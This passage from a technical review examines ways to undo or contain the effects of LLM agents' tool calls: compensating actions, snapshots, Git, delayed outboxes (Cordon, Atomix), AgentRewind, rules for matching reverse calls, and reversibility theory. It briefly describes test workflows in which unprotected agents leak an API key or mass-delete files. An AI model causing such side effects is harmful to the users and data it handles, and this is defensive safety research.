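Perera and colleagues argue that stopping for every harmless `print` would disrupt ordinary work. They also argue that no compensation system can help when a tool has side effects but no compensating action. Such a system can't reverse the effect, but it could still ask the user before making the call, or report afterwards that a charge remains so that the user can contact the bank. For future work, Perera and colleagues suggest adding a setting that lets users decide how RAC handles such tools, and asking a model whether a tool has side effects.

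A client that follows MCP's more cautious defaults assumes that a tool without annotations changes its environment, perhaps destructively. It would therefore treat an unannotated `charge_card` tool as risky, whereas RAC treats the tool as harmless if it has no known compensation. RAC could be as cautious as MCP if it ignored only the tools that a trusted server marks as read-only and warned the user about any other tool without an undo. Someone would have to mark `print` as read-only, but forgetting would only cause an unnecessary warning, whereas RAC's current approach can let a charge go unnoticed.

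## Saving state or delaying the effect instead of reversing the call

A reverse call works only if whoever wrote it knew everything the original call would change, but restoring a saved copy doesn't require that knowledge. In the earlier example, doubling the halved prices turned 9.99 into 10.00, but a copy of the price table saved before the halving would still contain 9.99.

In the notation used earlier for exact inverses, restoring a saved state *s* is an operation *r* with

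*r*(*x*) = *s* for every later state *x*.

If *r* restores a copy of state *s* saved before action *a*, then *r*(*a*(*s*)) = *s* whatever *a* does, provided the copy covers everything that *a* changed. Restoring it also erases good work that somebody did after the copy was made.

The other way to avoid a reverse call is to hold the effect back until somebody approves it. An unsent email needs no undo.

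### Open transactions and Git commits

GoEx offers versioning as an alternative to generated reverse calls. For a database, it makes the agent's change inside a transaction and leaves the transaction open. The user looks at the result, then either commits the change to make it permanent or rolls it back, without a model having to work out the reverse operation.

Patil and colleagues say that versioning guarantees reversal, which a generated reverse call can't do, but that it reduces performance more. Other users may also have to wait for the transaction to finish. If the agent changes every price at noon and the user doesn't review the changes until one, a colleague who wants to correct one of those prices may have to wait an hour. The guarantee ends when the user commits the transaction, so undoing a mistake discovered a week later requires a reverse call or a backup.

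For files, GoEx uses Git, which records successive versions of a folder. Git keeps the old versions, called commits, so a user can return to one long after approving later changes. Git tracks only the folder it was set up in, so GoEx confines the agent's file operations to that folder. Versions of a large folder can take up a lot of space, so GoEx may use Git LFS, an extension for large files, when the folder exceeds a default threshold of 200 MB.

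Git can also miss changes inside the folder. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared Git with its own runtime in 15 trials of five scripted agent failures. Git's restore and reset commands left a median of 73 differences, partly because they ignore files that Git isn't tracking, and the task could not continue properly in any trial. Adding Git's clean command, which deletes those files, raised the number of successful trials to 12, compared with 15 for Cordon's runtime. Git still failed when the agent had changed file permissions.

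A snapshot of the agent's whole sandbox can also capture running programs, but it takes longer. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), two existing sandboxes, E2B and CubeSandbox, took about 1.07 and 0.84 seconds to save one. An agent that saved a snapshot before each of 300 calls would spend four or five minutes on snapshots. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shortens this delay by saving only the files and memory that have changed since the last snapshot. It reports that the system added 1% to 3% to the completion time of system and database administration tasks.

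### Holding effects back for a check

Cordon saves local changes separately and delays outside effects. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent investigating an outage. It reads logs that happen to contain an API key (a secret code that gives access to a service), summarises them, writes a note about the fix and prepares a Slack message to the team. Cordon handles the task roughly like this:

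1. It writes the note to shadow state, a private version of the files that the agent can read but that leaves the real folder unchanged.
2. It puts the Slack message in an outbox instead of sending it.
3. It records that the message draws on the summary and that the summary draws on the logs.
4. It checks the whole task against the user's intent, the agent's permissions and the system's policy, and asks for approval if necessary.
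5. If everything passes, it copies the note to the real folder and sends the message. Otherwise, it discards the note and cancels the message.

A filter that checks only the outgoing message can miss a secret that the agent has encoded or paraphrased. Cordon can still stop the message if the key has been altered this way, because its record traces the message back to the logs.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 45 workflows, each designed to end in a harmful effect, such as leaking a secret or deleting a large number of files. An unprotected agent caused the harm in all 45. Defences modelled on existing ones, including output filters and sandbox rules, stopped 14, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built these workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon targets, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it handles other risks. Cordon didn't seem to interfere with ordinary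 work. On a subset of τ-bench, the agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it.

When the test setup approved every request, the mean task time rose from about 26 to 31 seconds. A person who has to notice, read and decide on each request will probably take much longer.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) compares delaying an effect with compensating for it more directly. Its runtime makes reversible calls, such as hotel reservations, straight away. It holds an email until the whole group of actions is ready to become final, and tells the agent that the email is queued. In 500 trials, an event such as a tool failure or a timeout aborted the task, so the email should not have gone out. Atomix sent none of these emails, while a system that relied on compensation sent 400 and one that restored checkpoints and repeated calls sent 200. In another 500 trials where the email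 should have gone out, every system sent it.

This protection depends on developers labelling each tool correctly. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the email tool, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 unwanted emails. Atomix also doesn't check what an email says. If an agent writes to the wrong person during a task that otherwise succeeds, Atomix will send the email unless the developer has added a check that catches it.

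### Rewinding the agent along with its files

After a restore, the agent's context may still describe files that no longer exist. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the context and the workspace files together before each decision the model makes. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint and write a note about what went wrong. AgentRewind then restores the files and the context and adds the note to the context.

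One AgentRewind test case shows why restoring a saved copy can be better than recreating lost files. The agent had to fix a library for astronomy files and leave six deliberately malformed test files unchanged. It ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six with valid files. Without AgentRewind, the agent created new malformed files, but their contents didn't match the originals, so it failed the task. An agent that restarted from the beginning got the originals back but lost its fixes to the library, and it still hadn't completed the task after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to just before the overwrite, kept its fixes and passed.

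On 82 engineering tasks with GPT-5.4, AgentRewind raised the success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. The researchers built this benchmark themselves, and it includes many operations that ordinary tools can't undo, which probably favours rewinding. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, the rate rose less, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

Restoring only the context was worse than never rewinding. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the context but left the files as they were, success on the 82 tasks fell to 43.9%, probably because the agent was working from an outdated description of its files. Leaving out the note reduced success to 51.2%, presumably because agents repeated their mistakes.

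Restoring state won't fix a bad plan, either. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an LLM to analyse 95 failed runs. It classified 35 as runs where restoring the agent's own state would have been enough. It attributed 56 to the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agent would have met the same problem again after a restore. The researchers didn't rerun the agents to test these classifications.

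### Drafts, trash and dry runs

The same principles can apply to the APIs that agents use. In *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, the blogger miclchen proposes a layer between agents and services that saves emails as drafts, moves deleted files to the trash and marks new calendar events as tentative. Saving an email as a draft delays sending it. Moving a file to the trash takes effect at once but preserves the file, at least until someone empties the trash. Marking an event as tentative protects less if the calendar has already emailed the guests.

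Somebody then has to review the drafts. miclchen roughly estimates that a person could review 20 routine actions in two to five minutes. At that speed, a reviewer could easily miss an email with the wrong recipient. The agent may also treat a draft as sent and write a follow-up that reaches the recipient before the original. Telling the agent that the email is waiting, as Atomix does, reduces this risk, but the agent then has to plan around an email that may never go out.

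AWS (Amazon's cloud service) and Kubernetes (a system for running software across many machines) already offer dry runs for some operations. Patil and colleagues suggest that other services could use dry runs to show the user a preview for approval. For the price cut, the preview could list the old and new price of every product. But the preview can go out of date. A dry run might show an available seat that somebody else buys before the user approves the booking.

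### Services the operator can't copy and effects that can't wait

An agent's operator can snapshot only the systems they control. A travel company can't restore yesterday's copy of an airline's database, and doing so would erase other customers' bookings. Planarian (Guo et al.) therefore restores local files and programs from a snapshot but reverses changes to remote services with compensating actions. It rejects any call it can't compensate. For remote services that don't keep their own versions, the operator still needs a reverse call.

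Planarian can at least base that call on saved data. The prototype supports SQL databases. In the same transaction as each command, it records the old values of any rows the command will change and the keys of any rows it adds. To undo the command, Planarian writes the old values back and deletes the added rows. It would restore the price of 9.99 correctly without needing a record that the agent had halved it. This method needs access to the data before the change, which an airline's booking API may not give.

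Delaying an effect doesn't work when the next step depends on it. An agent can't get a confirmation reference for a flight it hasn't booked, and the last seat may sell while the booking waits for approval. Atomix, by Mohammadi and colleagues, therefore makes reservations immediately and cancels them if the task fails. An agent dealing with an outage may likewise need to restart a server before anyone can review the decision.

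Wang and colleagues point out that a restored agent may also repeat an earlier request in slightly different words. A server that would have ignored an exact repeat may treat the reworded request as new.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

When an action has no undo, GoEx relies on damage confinement, the access limits introduced earlier. It selects which credentials to supply by searching the user's request for the name of a service.

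This text search is crude. "Email Ana the summary, but keep it off Slack" contains the word "Slack", so it could unlock the service the user wanted to avoid. Developers can replace the search with their own rule. Patil and colleagues leave open how best to find the smallest set of permissions for a task. A model could propose permissions for almost any request, but they expect permissions that people work out in advance to give stronger guarantees.

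Even an agent limited to the right service can often do more than its task requires. An assistant that can email the user's boss can usually email anyone else. Read-only access would prevent that, but the assistant couldn't do its job. Permission to email only the boss would let it send the message and keep a sensitive email from reaching a stranger, although the assistant could still send the boss the wrong email.

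## How much of the call must match: name, arguments or prior state

An agent that works with services its operator can't copy still needs reverse calls, and for each undo GoEx has to check whether an entry in its reversion set fits. Patil and colleagues leave the policy to developers. They write that the name alone may be enough to identify the reverse call for some APIs, while for others it may be critical that every parameter matches. Their one example is the Slack message mentioned earlier, where the number of messages to delete could be an argument. They don't work the example through, but doing so shows that neither policy is quite right, even for Slack.

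### One message and three

Suppose the sending function takes a channel and a list of messages, and the deleting function removes a given number of the channel's latest messages. The agent posts one message, and GoEx stores this pair:

```
(send_slack_message(channel="launch", messages=["Doors open at nine"]),
 delete_slack_message(channel="launch", count=1))
```

The agent then posts three messages in one call, and the user asks to undo it. If GoEx matches on the name and reuses the stored call unchanged, it deletes one message and leaves two. If the agent had posted the three messages first, the stored call would contain `count=3`, and undoing a later single message would also delete two older ones. The user can easily remove leftover messages later, but may be unable to recover two deleted messages from colleagues.

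Requiring every argument to match prevents both mistakes, but it also stops GoEx from reusing the entry for "Doors open at ten", which needs the same undo. The undo for this function depends on the number of messages, so a good rule would compare the length of the list and ignore its contents.

A call with the right count can still delete the wrong message, for the same reason that the undo in the earlier example could remove an emoji from the wrong one. If Ben replies before the user asks for the undo, `count=1` deletes Ben's message.

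### Slack's real calls

Slack's own API identifies each message directly. Slack's *chat.postMessage method* takes a channel and a text, and its reply contains the channel's ID and a timestamp called `ts`. Slack's *chat.delete method* requires a channel and a `ts`, and deletes the one message they identify. It has no count argument. Leaving out the access token, a post and its undo look like this:

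```
chat.postMessage(channel="launch", text="Doors open at nine")
    reply: channel="C123ABC456", ts="1503435956.000247"

chat.delete(channel="C123ABC456", ts="1503435956.000247")
```

Posting three messages takes three calls, which return three timestamps, so undoing them takes three deletions. Each deletion needs the channel as well as the timestamp because a timestamp is unique only within its channel, according to Slack's *A message was sent to a channel*. It is safest to take the channel from the API's response, which identifies the conversation where the message was posted. The agent's original call may instead contain a channel's name, or a user's ID if it messaged that person directly.

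Neither of GoEx's two policies can supply the timestamp, because the original call doesn't contain it. Suppose the agent posts the same reminder to the same channel on Monday and on Tuesday, and the user wants Tuesday's removed. All the arguments are equal, so even the strict policy finds a match, but the stored reverse call contains Monday's timestamp, so GoEx would try to delete Monday's reminder. If that one had already been deleted, Slack would return the error `message_not_found`. Tuesday's reminder stays up in both cases. The strict policy would also have found no match if one word of the reminder had changed, even though deleting a Slack message doesn't depend on its text.

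Whether the message can be deleted this way also depends on the original call's token and optional arguments. A bot's token can delete only messages that the same bot posted, so an undo may fail if it runs under a different token. Slack also lets some apps post under a user's name and photo by setting optional arguments such as `username`, and `chat.delete` can't remove a message that impersonates another user. A developer who tests the pair only on ordinary messages could promise an undo that doesn't work in these cases.

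### Four matching rules

Sometimes an argument changes which function the undo needs. When an agent schedules a Slack message, Slack returns an ID, which Slack's *chat.deleteScheduledMessage method* can then use to withdraw the message. Suppose a developer wraps scheduled and immediate sending in one function, `post(channel, text, send_at)`, which schedules the message if `send_at` contains a time and posts it at once otherwise. Undoing `post` then takes one of two calls, depending on `send_at`.

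The table compares four rules that GoEx could use for such a function. Under the first three, the model fills in identifiers such as timestamps, and the rule only determines whether the stored undo is the right kind. The fourth, a template with an input mapping, also specifies where the identifiers come from. RAC accepts such templates from developers.

| Matching rule | Applies a wrong undo when | Misses a right undo when |
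|---|---|---|
| Same name | The arguments or the prior state call for a different undo | Never, once the name has an entry |
| Same name, and the same values for arguments that change the effect | The developer overlooked such an argument, or the prior state calls for a different undo | The developer listed an argument that makes no difference |
| Same name, and every argument equal | The prior state calls for a different undo | Any argument differs without affecting the undo |
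| Template with an input mapping | The template lacks a case or takes a value from the wrong place | Nobody saved a value it needs, or its conditions are narrower than necessary |

Matching on the name alone would fail for `post` once the agent scheduled a message. If the stored entry came from an immediate post, GoEx would try to undo the new message with `chat.delete`. That call would fail because Slack hasn't posted the message yet, and the message would still go out as scheduled.

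A developer can fix this by adding `send_at` to the rule. The rule should check only whether `send_at` contains a time, because a message scheduled for nine needs the same undo as one scheduled for ten, and requiring the same time would stop them from sharing an entry. As with the length of the list, the rule should test a property of the argument instead of its exact value.

The developer also has to find every argument that matters, and it is easy to miss one. Waghmare and Sufi describe an AI reviewer that suggested rating `browser_find`, a browser search tool, as having no effect. The reviewer had missed an option for naming an output file. Slack's posting call has 17 optional arguments, and few developers will test the undo with each of them.

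Requiring every argument to be equal avoids that search and can work well for an agent that repeats the same few calls, such as putting a shop's website into maintenance mode every Sunday night. For most other work, this rule rarely finds a match, so the model writes an untested undo.

A template for `post` could look like this:

```
send_at empty:  chat.delete(channel <- reply, ts <- reply)
send_at given:  chat.deleteScheduledMessage(channel <- reply,
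                    scheduled_message_id <- reply)
```

The template works for any text, channel and time, and it never deletes Tuesday's reminder instead of Monday's. But if the connection drops before the reply arrives, the mapping has no reply to read. The template also lacks a case for a scheduled message that Slack has already posted. Undoing that message requires `chat.delete`, and the agent would have to find the message's timestamp in the channel's history. The developer can add this case, but the runtime must then check the current state to choose between the cases.

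### When equal arguments are not enough

The state before the call can also change the undo. Suppose an agent has a function `write_file(path, text)` that creates a file if there is none at that path and replaces the contents if there is. On Monday, the agent makes this call in a folder that has no report:

```
write_file(path="report.txt", text="Draft")
```

The user asks to undo the call. GoEx deletes the file, which returns the folder to its earlier state, and records that the reversal worked. On Tuesday, the user saves a ten-page report as `report.txt`. The agent then repeats Monday's call exactly, replacing the report with the word "Draft", and the user asks for another undo. The name, path and text all match the stored entry, whose reversal worked before, so GoEx deletes the file instead of restoring the ten-page report.

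The right undo on Tuesday was to write the ten pages back, and only something that had saved them could do so. Matching more of the call wouldn't help, because there is nothing left in the call to match. The runtime has to look at the path before it writes and save what it finds:

```
no file at path before the call:  delete_file(path <- original call)
file at path before the call:     write_file(path <- original call,
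                                      text <- saved contents)
```

If the runtime applies the wrong case, deleting a file that existed before destroys the user's work, whereas writing old contents to a path that was empty only leaves an unwanted file behind. So if the runtime can't determine whether the file existed, it should ask the user before deleting anything.

### Uniform and non-uniform reversibility

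Planning theory can describe the problem with `write_file` precisely. In *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021) study whether a program can work out, from a formal description of some actions, which of them can be reversed by others. They and other planning researchers distinguish two properties. Let *S* be a set of states, *a* an action and *π* a sequence of actions.

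- *a* is *S*-reversible if, for every state *s* in *S* where *a* can run, there is some *π* with *π*(*a*(*s*)) = *s*.
- *a* is uniformly *S*-reversible if there is one *π* with *π*(*a*(*s*)) = *s* for every state *s* in *S* where *a* can run.

Plain reversibility allows a different reverse sequence for each starting state, while uniform reversibility requires one sequence that works for all of them.

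The call `write_file("report.txt", "Draft")` is reversible but not uniformly reversible. Whether the folder starts with no report or with the ten-page report, it ends up with a report containing "Draft", so no fixed sequence of calls can restore both starting states. The same problem arises with the flag that may already have been on.

A stored undo that is a finished call is safe to reuse for an identical call only if the call is uniformly reversible over *S*, the set of states in which the agent will make it. A developer can make *S* smaller. For example, if the agent may write only to an empty folder that the runtime has just created, and only once to each path, then *S* contains no state in which the file already exists, and deleting the file is always the correct undo.

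Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021), in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, proved a stricter result for the case where *S* contains every possible state. As Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026), in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, restate it, an action then has a single reverse sequence only if its precondition mentions everything that the action and the reverse sequence touch. A precondition is what must be true before an action can run. `write_file` runs whether or not the file exists and whatever the file contains, so it can't pass. A developer could replace it with two functions that do:

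| Function | Runs only if | Undo |
|---|---|---|
| `create_file(path, text)` | No file exists at `path` | `remove_file(path, text)` |
| `replace_text(path, old, new)` | The file contains exactly `old` | `replace_text(path, new, old)` |

The call in the second row works because the prior state is one of its arguments. Two calls to `replace_text` with equal arguments must have started from the same contents, so equal arguments are enough for this function. The agent has to read the file before making the call, which adds a step but also gives it the old text for the undo.

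Morak and colleagues extend the definitions from single calls to functions with parameters. In their example, unloading undoes loading for any package, truck and location, as long as all three are the same both times. To capture this, they had to specify both the reverse function and how its parameters correspond to those of the original, which is what an input mapping does. In their definition of uniform reversibility, this correspondence can't depend on the state. A template that also draws on the reply and the saved prior state can handle `write_file` and Slack's timestamps too.

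They also warn that a reverse sequence can break when two parameters refer to the same object. For example, a developer might declare that `delete_file(destination)` undoes `copy_file(source, destination)`. If an agent copies a file onto itself, the copy may change nothing, but the undo deletes the original. The developer can prevent this by adding a condition that the two paths differ.

#### Actions with several outcomes

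Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, study actions that can have more than one outcome, using definitions they credit to a 2024 paper by Med and colleagues. The reverse is a policy, which specifies what to do in each state, instead of a fixed sequence. An action is weakly reversible if, after every possible outcome, at least one path under the policy leads back to the starting state. It is strongly reversible if the starting state always remains reachable under the policy and is the only state where the policy can end. This definition assumes that repeated attempts eventually succeed. As before, reversibility is uniform if one policy works for every starting state.

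Weak reversibility guarantees very little. A policy that allows both deleting `report.txt` and writing the ten pages back counts as a uniform weak reverse of the earlier call, because in every case one of the two leads to the right state. An agent following this policy would have to guess which one to choose, and ruling that out requires strong reversibility.

In their shopping example, one policy is enough. To undo an order, the agent cancels it if it hasn't shipped and returns the item if it has. The agent then searches for the product again and puts it back in the cart, where it was before the order. One policy covers both cases because the agent can look up whether the order has shipped. After `write_file`, by contrast, reading the file doesn't show what it contained before.

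So a runtime needs to save information before the call only when it can't recover that information afterwards. For the order, it can wait and check, though the cost of the undo may become much higher in the meantime. In the example, returning to a full cart costs at least 3 units before shipping and at least 12 after. Neither cost has an upper limit, since the product may repeatedly become unavailable while the agent is trying to add it again.

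POLAR, the gate that Kang and colleagues built to check calls in advance, allows for conditions of this kind. Its catalogue contains some inverses that always count and others that count only if a stated condition holds in the current state. The researchers classified 979 accepted undo sequences by their weakest step, which was an unconditional inverse in 38% of the sequences, a conditional inverse in 30% and a compensation in 32%. The catalogue for airline tasks contained no unconditional inverses. These figures describe how a human author judged the tools, since the gate never ran the sequences to see whether they worked. They still suggest that a table matched on names alone would suit only a minority of such calls.

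### An illustration with 1,000 undo requests

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Over a year, users ask GoEx to undo 1,000 calls, spread evenly over 50 API names. When the model writes a new undo, that undo is wrong 4% of the time. In 10% of calls, an argument changes the call's effect, so the usual undo for that name is wrong.

| Matching rule | Undos the model writes | Wrong when new | Wrong when reused | Total wrong |
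|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 50 | 2 | 95 | 97 |
| Every argument equal | 1,000 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Template with two forms per name | 100 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

With name-only matching, the model writes one undo for each of the 50 names, and 4% of those, or 2, are wrong. GoEx reuses these undos for the other 950 requests, but 10% of those requests, or 95, need a different undo. With full matching, assuming no call repeats its arguments exactly, the model writes all 1,000 undos and gets 40 wrong. With templates, it writes an ordinary form and an unusual form for each name, 100 in total, and gets 4 wrong.

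The calculation depends on several favourable assumptions: GoEx detects every failed undo and has a correct replacement by the next request, the model or the mapping always fills in the right identifiers, and the prior state never matters. It also assumes that each name has exactly two forms and that GoEx always picks the right one. If templates are harder for the model to write than single calls, which seems likely, the figure of 4 is too low.

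The figure of 97 wrong undos also favors name-only matching because it is based on the assumption that the first call under each name is ordinary. If 10% of those first calls are unusual too, GoEx sometimes stores an unusual undo and then applies it to ordinary calls. The chance that a stored undo and a later call are of different kinds is then 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, which raises the number of wrong undos to about 173.

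The comparison between the two simplest rules comes down to two rates. Let *N* be the number of requests, *M* the number of names, *g* the share of new undos that are wrong and *q* the share of calls whose arguments change the effect. Then

name only: *gM* + *q*(*N* − *M*)

every argument equal, with no repeats: *gN*

The difference between them is (*q* − *g*)(*N* − *M*), so name-only matching produces fewer wrong undos exactly when *q* is smaller than *g*. This happens when the model makes mistakes in writing new undos more often than different arguments make a reused undo unsuitable.

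*g* can vary a lot. In the EvoUndo experiments on agents' own software, the comparable rate was 41% at the first attempt and about 4% after repairs. If *g* were 41% here, full matching would produce 410 wrong undos, name-only matching about 116 and templates 41. Templates produce the fewest wrong undos at both rates because they keep the number of new undos small while still taking the arguments into account.

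The example also shows how name-only matching undermines the hope stated in GoEx that the model will "be wrong at most once". Of the 97 wrong undos, 95 come from entries that were correct for the call they came from. GoEx could withdraw an entry after it fails, which would limit the failures to one per name. With 20 requests per name, this would reduce the expected number of wrong undos to about 44, but it would also leave about 535 of the 1,000 requests with no undo. For example, a failure on a single scheduled message would remove an undo that works for ordinary posts.

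Full matching guarantees that an entry that is right for one call is right for every call it covers, but only because GoEx uses each entry once. This guarantee is useful only when an entry covers many calls.

### Cautious defaults with exceptions

A developer who can't work out every case in advance can start with a cautious default and list exceptions. Waghmare and Sufi use this method to classify calls by how hard they are to undo. They give each tool a base class that reflects its broadest possible effect. Ordered rules then assign different classes to narrower forms of the call, and the first matching rule applies. If an argument is missing or no rule matches, the call keeps its base class. A tool the system doesn't recognise goes into the most severe class.

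Their system only classifies calls and doesn't supply the undo. The same structure would suit a table of reverse calls, however. For Slack's posting call, it might look like this:

1. If the call contains only a channel and a text, use `chat.delete` with the channel and timestamp from the reply.
2. If the call also contains `thread_ts`, which makes the message a reply to another one, do the same.
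3. Otherwise, tell the user that there is no tested undo.

The exceptions describe calls that the developer has tested. A rule that allowed every call except those containing `username` would be shorter, but it would also allow calls with arguments that the developer forgot or that Slack adds later. The list above sends those calls to the default, so GoEx will sometimes offer no undo where one would have worked, for instance when the agent has only switched off link previews.

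Waghmare and Sufi likewise recommend that a rule for lowering a tool's class identify a narrow, positively defined form. They warn that a database query beginning with SELECT, the SQL command for reading data, can still do harm. Such a query can call a function stored in the database. A rule that looked only at the first word would classify `SELECT delete_old_orders()` as a read, even though it could delete thousands of rows.

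They ran 738 checks on their implementation, covering 40 tools and 58 rules that lower a tool's class, and all passed. The checks included ordinary values, missing arguments, arguments of the wrong type and some awkward web addresses and queries. This is good evidence that the program applies the rules as written. The checks would probably have caught errors such as two rules in the wrong order or a crash when an argument was missing.

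The checks can't show that the rules are true, because Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from the same rules. If somebody added the mistaken rule that every query beginning with SELECT is harmless, the matching check would submit such a query. The program would return the expected answer, "no effect", and the check would pass without anyone looking at a database to see whether rows had disappeared. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge this limitation.

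Testing whether a rule is true requires running the call and checking what changed. Waghmare and Sufi initially ran nine such tests, covering two families of rules. Two previews of file edits left the files unchanged, four real edits changed files that were then restored from a saved copy, and three simple queries left a test database unchanged. Later experiments with other tools found one exception, where a documented undo for a Git commit doesn't fully work during a merge. The nine observations and this exception are better evidence of whether the classes are right than the 738 checks are.

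### Choosing a rule for an API

A developer can't usually prove that an undo is right for every call. Faber and colleagues note that deciding whether an action has a reasonably short reverse sequence that works in every state is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in all cases. That is with a complete formal description of the actions, which Slack and airlines don't publish. The practical alternative is to vary one thing at a time on a test account:

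1. Write down every argument that the undo call needs and where its value comes from. If any value comes from the original call, the reply or the prior state, use a template with an input mapping.
2. Change each argument of the original call in turn and see whether the same undo still works. Give the template a separate case for each argument, or property of an argument, that changes the answer.
3. Make the same call from different starting states, such as with the file present and absent, or the flag on and off. If the undo differs, have the runtime save the relevant state before the call.
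4. Let things happen between the call and the undo. Send the scheduled message or ship the order. If this changes the undo, have the runtime check the current state before it chooses a case.
5. Make "no tested undo" the answer for any call that fits none of the cases.

For few APIs will the name alone be enough to determine the undo. It might be enough for `mute_microphone()`, if the call takes no arguments and returns an error when the microphone is already muted. The undo is then always `unmute_microphone()`, but the runtime must still not run it after a call that returned the error.

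Requiring every argument to match is a reasonable stopgap for an API that nobody has had time to study, provided the runtime also compares the relevant prior state. Matches will be rare, but a hastily written template could do more harm.

A developer could choose a rule for a particular API by measuring how often each one goes wrong on real calls. They would replay a log of agents' calls under one name on a test system. After each call, they would try the undo that each rule selects from earlier entries and compare the resulting state with the state before the call. This gives the share of each rule's chosen undos that fail. Trying the stored undos that a rule rejected gives the share of correct undos that it missed. Testing a fresh undo written by the model for each call gives *g* for the same API.

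Patil and colleagues report no such figures for GoEx. The test would not need to be enormous, because a rule that makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials probably has a true error rate below 1% (the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/300). This bound applies only to calls like those in the log. The test system must also start from realistic states. If all 300 trials of `write_file` started in an empty folder, deleting the new file would always appear to be a correct undo, even though deletion can't restore a file that was overwritten.

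## What counts as undone: exact restoration, acceptable compensation and later changes

A developer who tests an undo action compares the state it leaves with the state before the original call, and somebody has to decide what counts as a match. Suppose an agent deletes a paragraph from a team's shared report at noon. Ben corrects a sales figure elsewhere in the report at one o'clock, and at two the user asks for the paragraph back. Deciding whether an undo is exact enough takes three choices:

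1. Which state to compare. The developer could compare only the text, or also the comments, the sharing settings and any emails the editor sent about the change.
2. What difference to tolerate. The user may be content if the paragraph returns without its comments.
3. Whether other people's later work must survive. Restoring the noon copy brings back the paragraph but erases Ben's correction.

A narrow comparison can make a bad undo look good, as when GoEx compares only file names, so it helps if the developer writes down what the comparison covers. Waghmare and Sufi call an undo exact if everything they compare matches the original state. In their Git tests, they compared the latest commit on the branch, the staged and working files, and the markers of an unfinished merge, but not Git's log of past branch positions or the timestamps in its index. For the database SQLite, they compared the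 tables and rows but not the layout of the file on disk.

How far the result of an undo may differ from the original state depends on what the user now wants. Zhai and colleagues judge compensation by the user's revised request, so the same cancellation fee can be fine for one trip and unacceptable for another. The idea of compensation predates sagas. Gray (1981) compared a committed transaction to a contract, which the law can annul only if it was illegal. People adjust other bad contracts with further transactions.

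The definition of an exact inverse used so far, *u*(*a*(*s*)) = *s*, assumes that nothing happens between the action and the undo, so it doesn't cover the choice about later work.

### Undoing an action that other people have built on

Let *b* stand for the work that other people do after the agent's action *a* and before the undo *u*. The team wants the report as it would be if the agent had never touched it and Ben had made his correction anyway:

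*u*(*b*(*a*(*s*))) = *b*(*s*).

This is essentially the criterion that Korth, Levy and Silberschatz proposed for databases. They compare the real history *X* of the original transaction, the later transactions and the compensation with a hypothetical history *Y* of only the later transactions. They consider only later transactions that read data the original had changed, which they call dependent transactions. The compensation is sound if both histories lead from the starting state *S* to the same final state, or *X*(*S*) = *Y*(*S*).

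Restoring a saved copy always gives *s*, so it fails this test whenever *b* has changed anything that the copy covers. A reverse call passes if *u* and *b* commute, meaning that they give the same result in either order from every state. Then

*u*(*b*(*a*(*s*))) = *b*(*u*(*a*(*s*))) = *b*(*s*).

The first step swaps *u* and *b*, and the second uses the fact that *u* reverses *a*. Suppose a customer has 10 loyalty points and an agent wrongly adds 20, which the undo will subtract. If the customer earns 5 points before the undo, the balance goes from 30 to 35 and then to 15, which is right because subtracting commutes with adding. If the shop instead doubles everyone's points before the undo, the balance goes from 30 to 60 and then to 40, when it should be 20, because subtracting doesn't commute with doubling.

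The proof requires *u* to be an exact inverse of *a* when nothing happens between them. Korth and colleagues make this their first constraint on any compensating transaction. In *Compensation methods to support generic graph editing*, Even and Spelt showed that a theorem prover could check this property for a hypertext editor's operations, over all possible database states and arguments. Each of their undo functions receives the original call's arguments and return value. Their function for adding a link returns true only if the link is new, and its undo removes the link only if that value was true. Adding Carla to a Slack channel she had already joined would likewise be safe to undo if the runtime recorded whether the call had added her.

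The other two constraints concern other transactions, which must see the data either before the compensation starts or after it finishes. Also, if a condition held at the start and the later transactions alone would ensure it, the compensation must not break it. An agent that cancels a ticket in one call and reclaims the airport tax in another can't normally guarantee the first constraint, because neither service will hide the intermediate state.

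#### A cancelled booking and a rejected customer

Soundness is too strict for some ordinary cases. In Korth and colleagues' example, one transaction reserves five seats on a 100-seat flight, the airline rejects a later request for three because the plane is full, and then the first customer cancels.

| | Reserved seats | Rejected requests |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 95 | 10 |
| After the booking of five | 100 | 10 |
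| After the request for three | 100 | 11 |
| After the cancellation | 95 | 11 |
| If nobody had booked the five | 98 | 10 |

The last two rows differ, so the compensation isn't sound, but the researchers call the outcome intuitively acceptable. The airline would probably accept it too, but the family that asked for three seats might not.

They therefore define weaker forms, which require only that the real outcome have a chosen relation to the hypothetical one. For example, the relation might require that if the hypothetical outcome keeps reservations within the number of seats, the real one does too. The airline example meets this requirement, since 95 and 98 are both below 100. Choosing the relation means choosing which differences to tolerate, while still taking later work into account.

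They can guarantee even this only under strict conditions. Two of their three theorems allow no if-statements in the later transactions, but the airline's rule for accepting a booking is an if-statement. They acknowledge that many practical transactions won't qualify and suggest letting only the qualifying ones read the data early. An agent that works through somebody else's API can't control which transactions read the data early. *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a later survey, reports that the literature still has no accepted standard theory of compensation.

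### Five classes of recovery

An agent's operator needs a simpler way to decide when to allow a call. Waghmare and Sufi sort calls into five Reversibility Classes and suggest an approval policy for each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since the call changes nothing within the stated boundary | Act without asking |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded prior state that no outsider has observed changing | Act, then notify the user |
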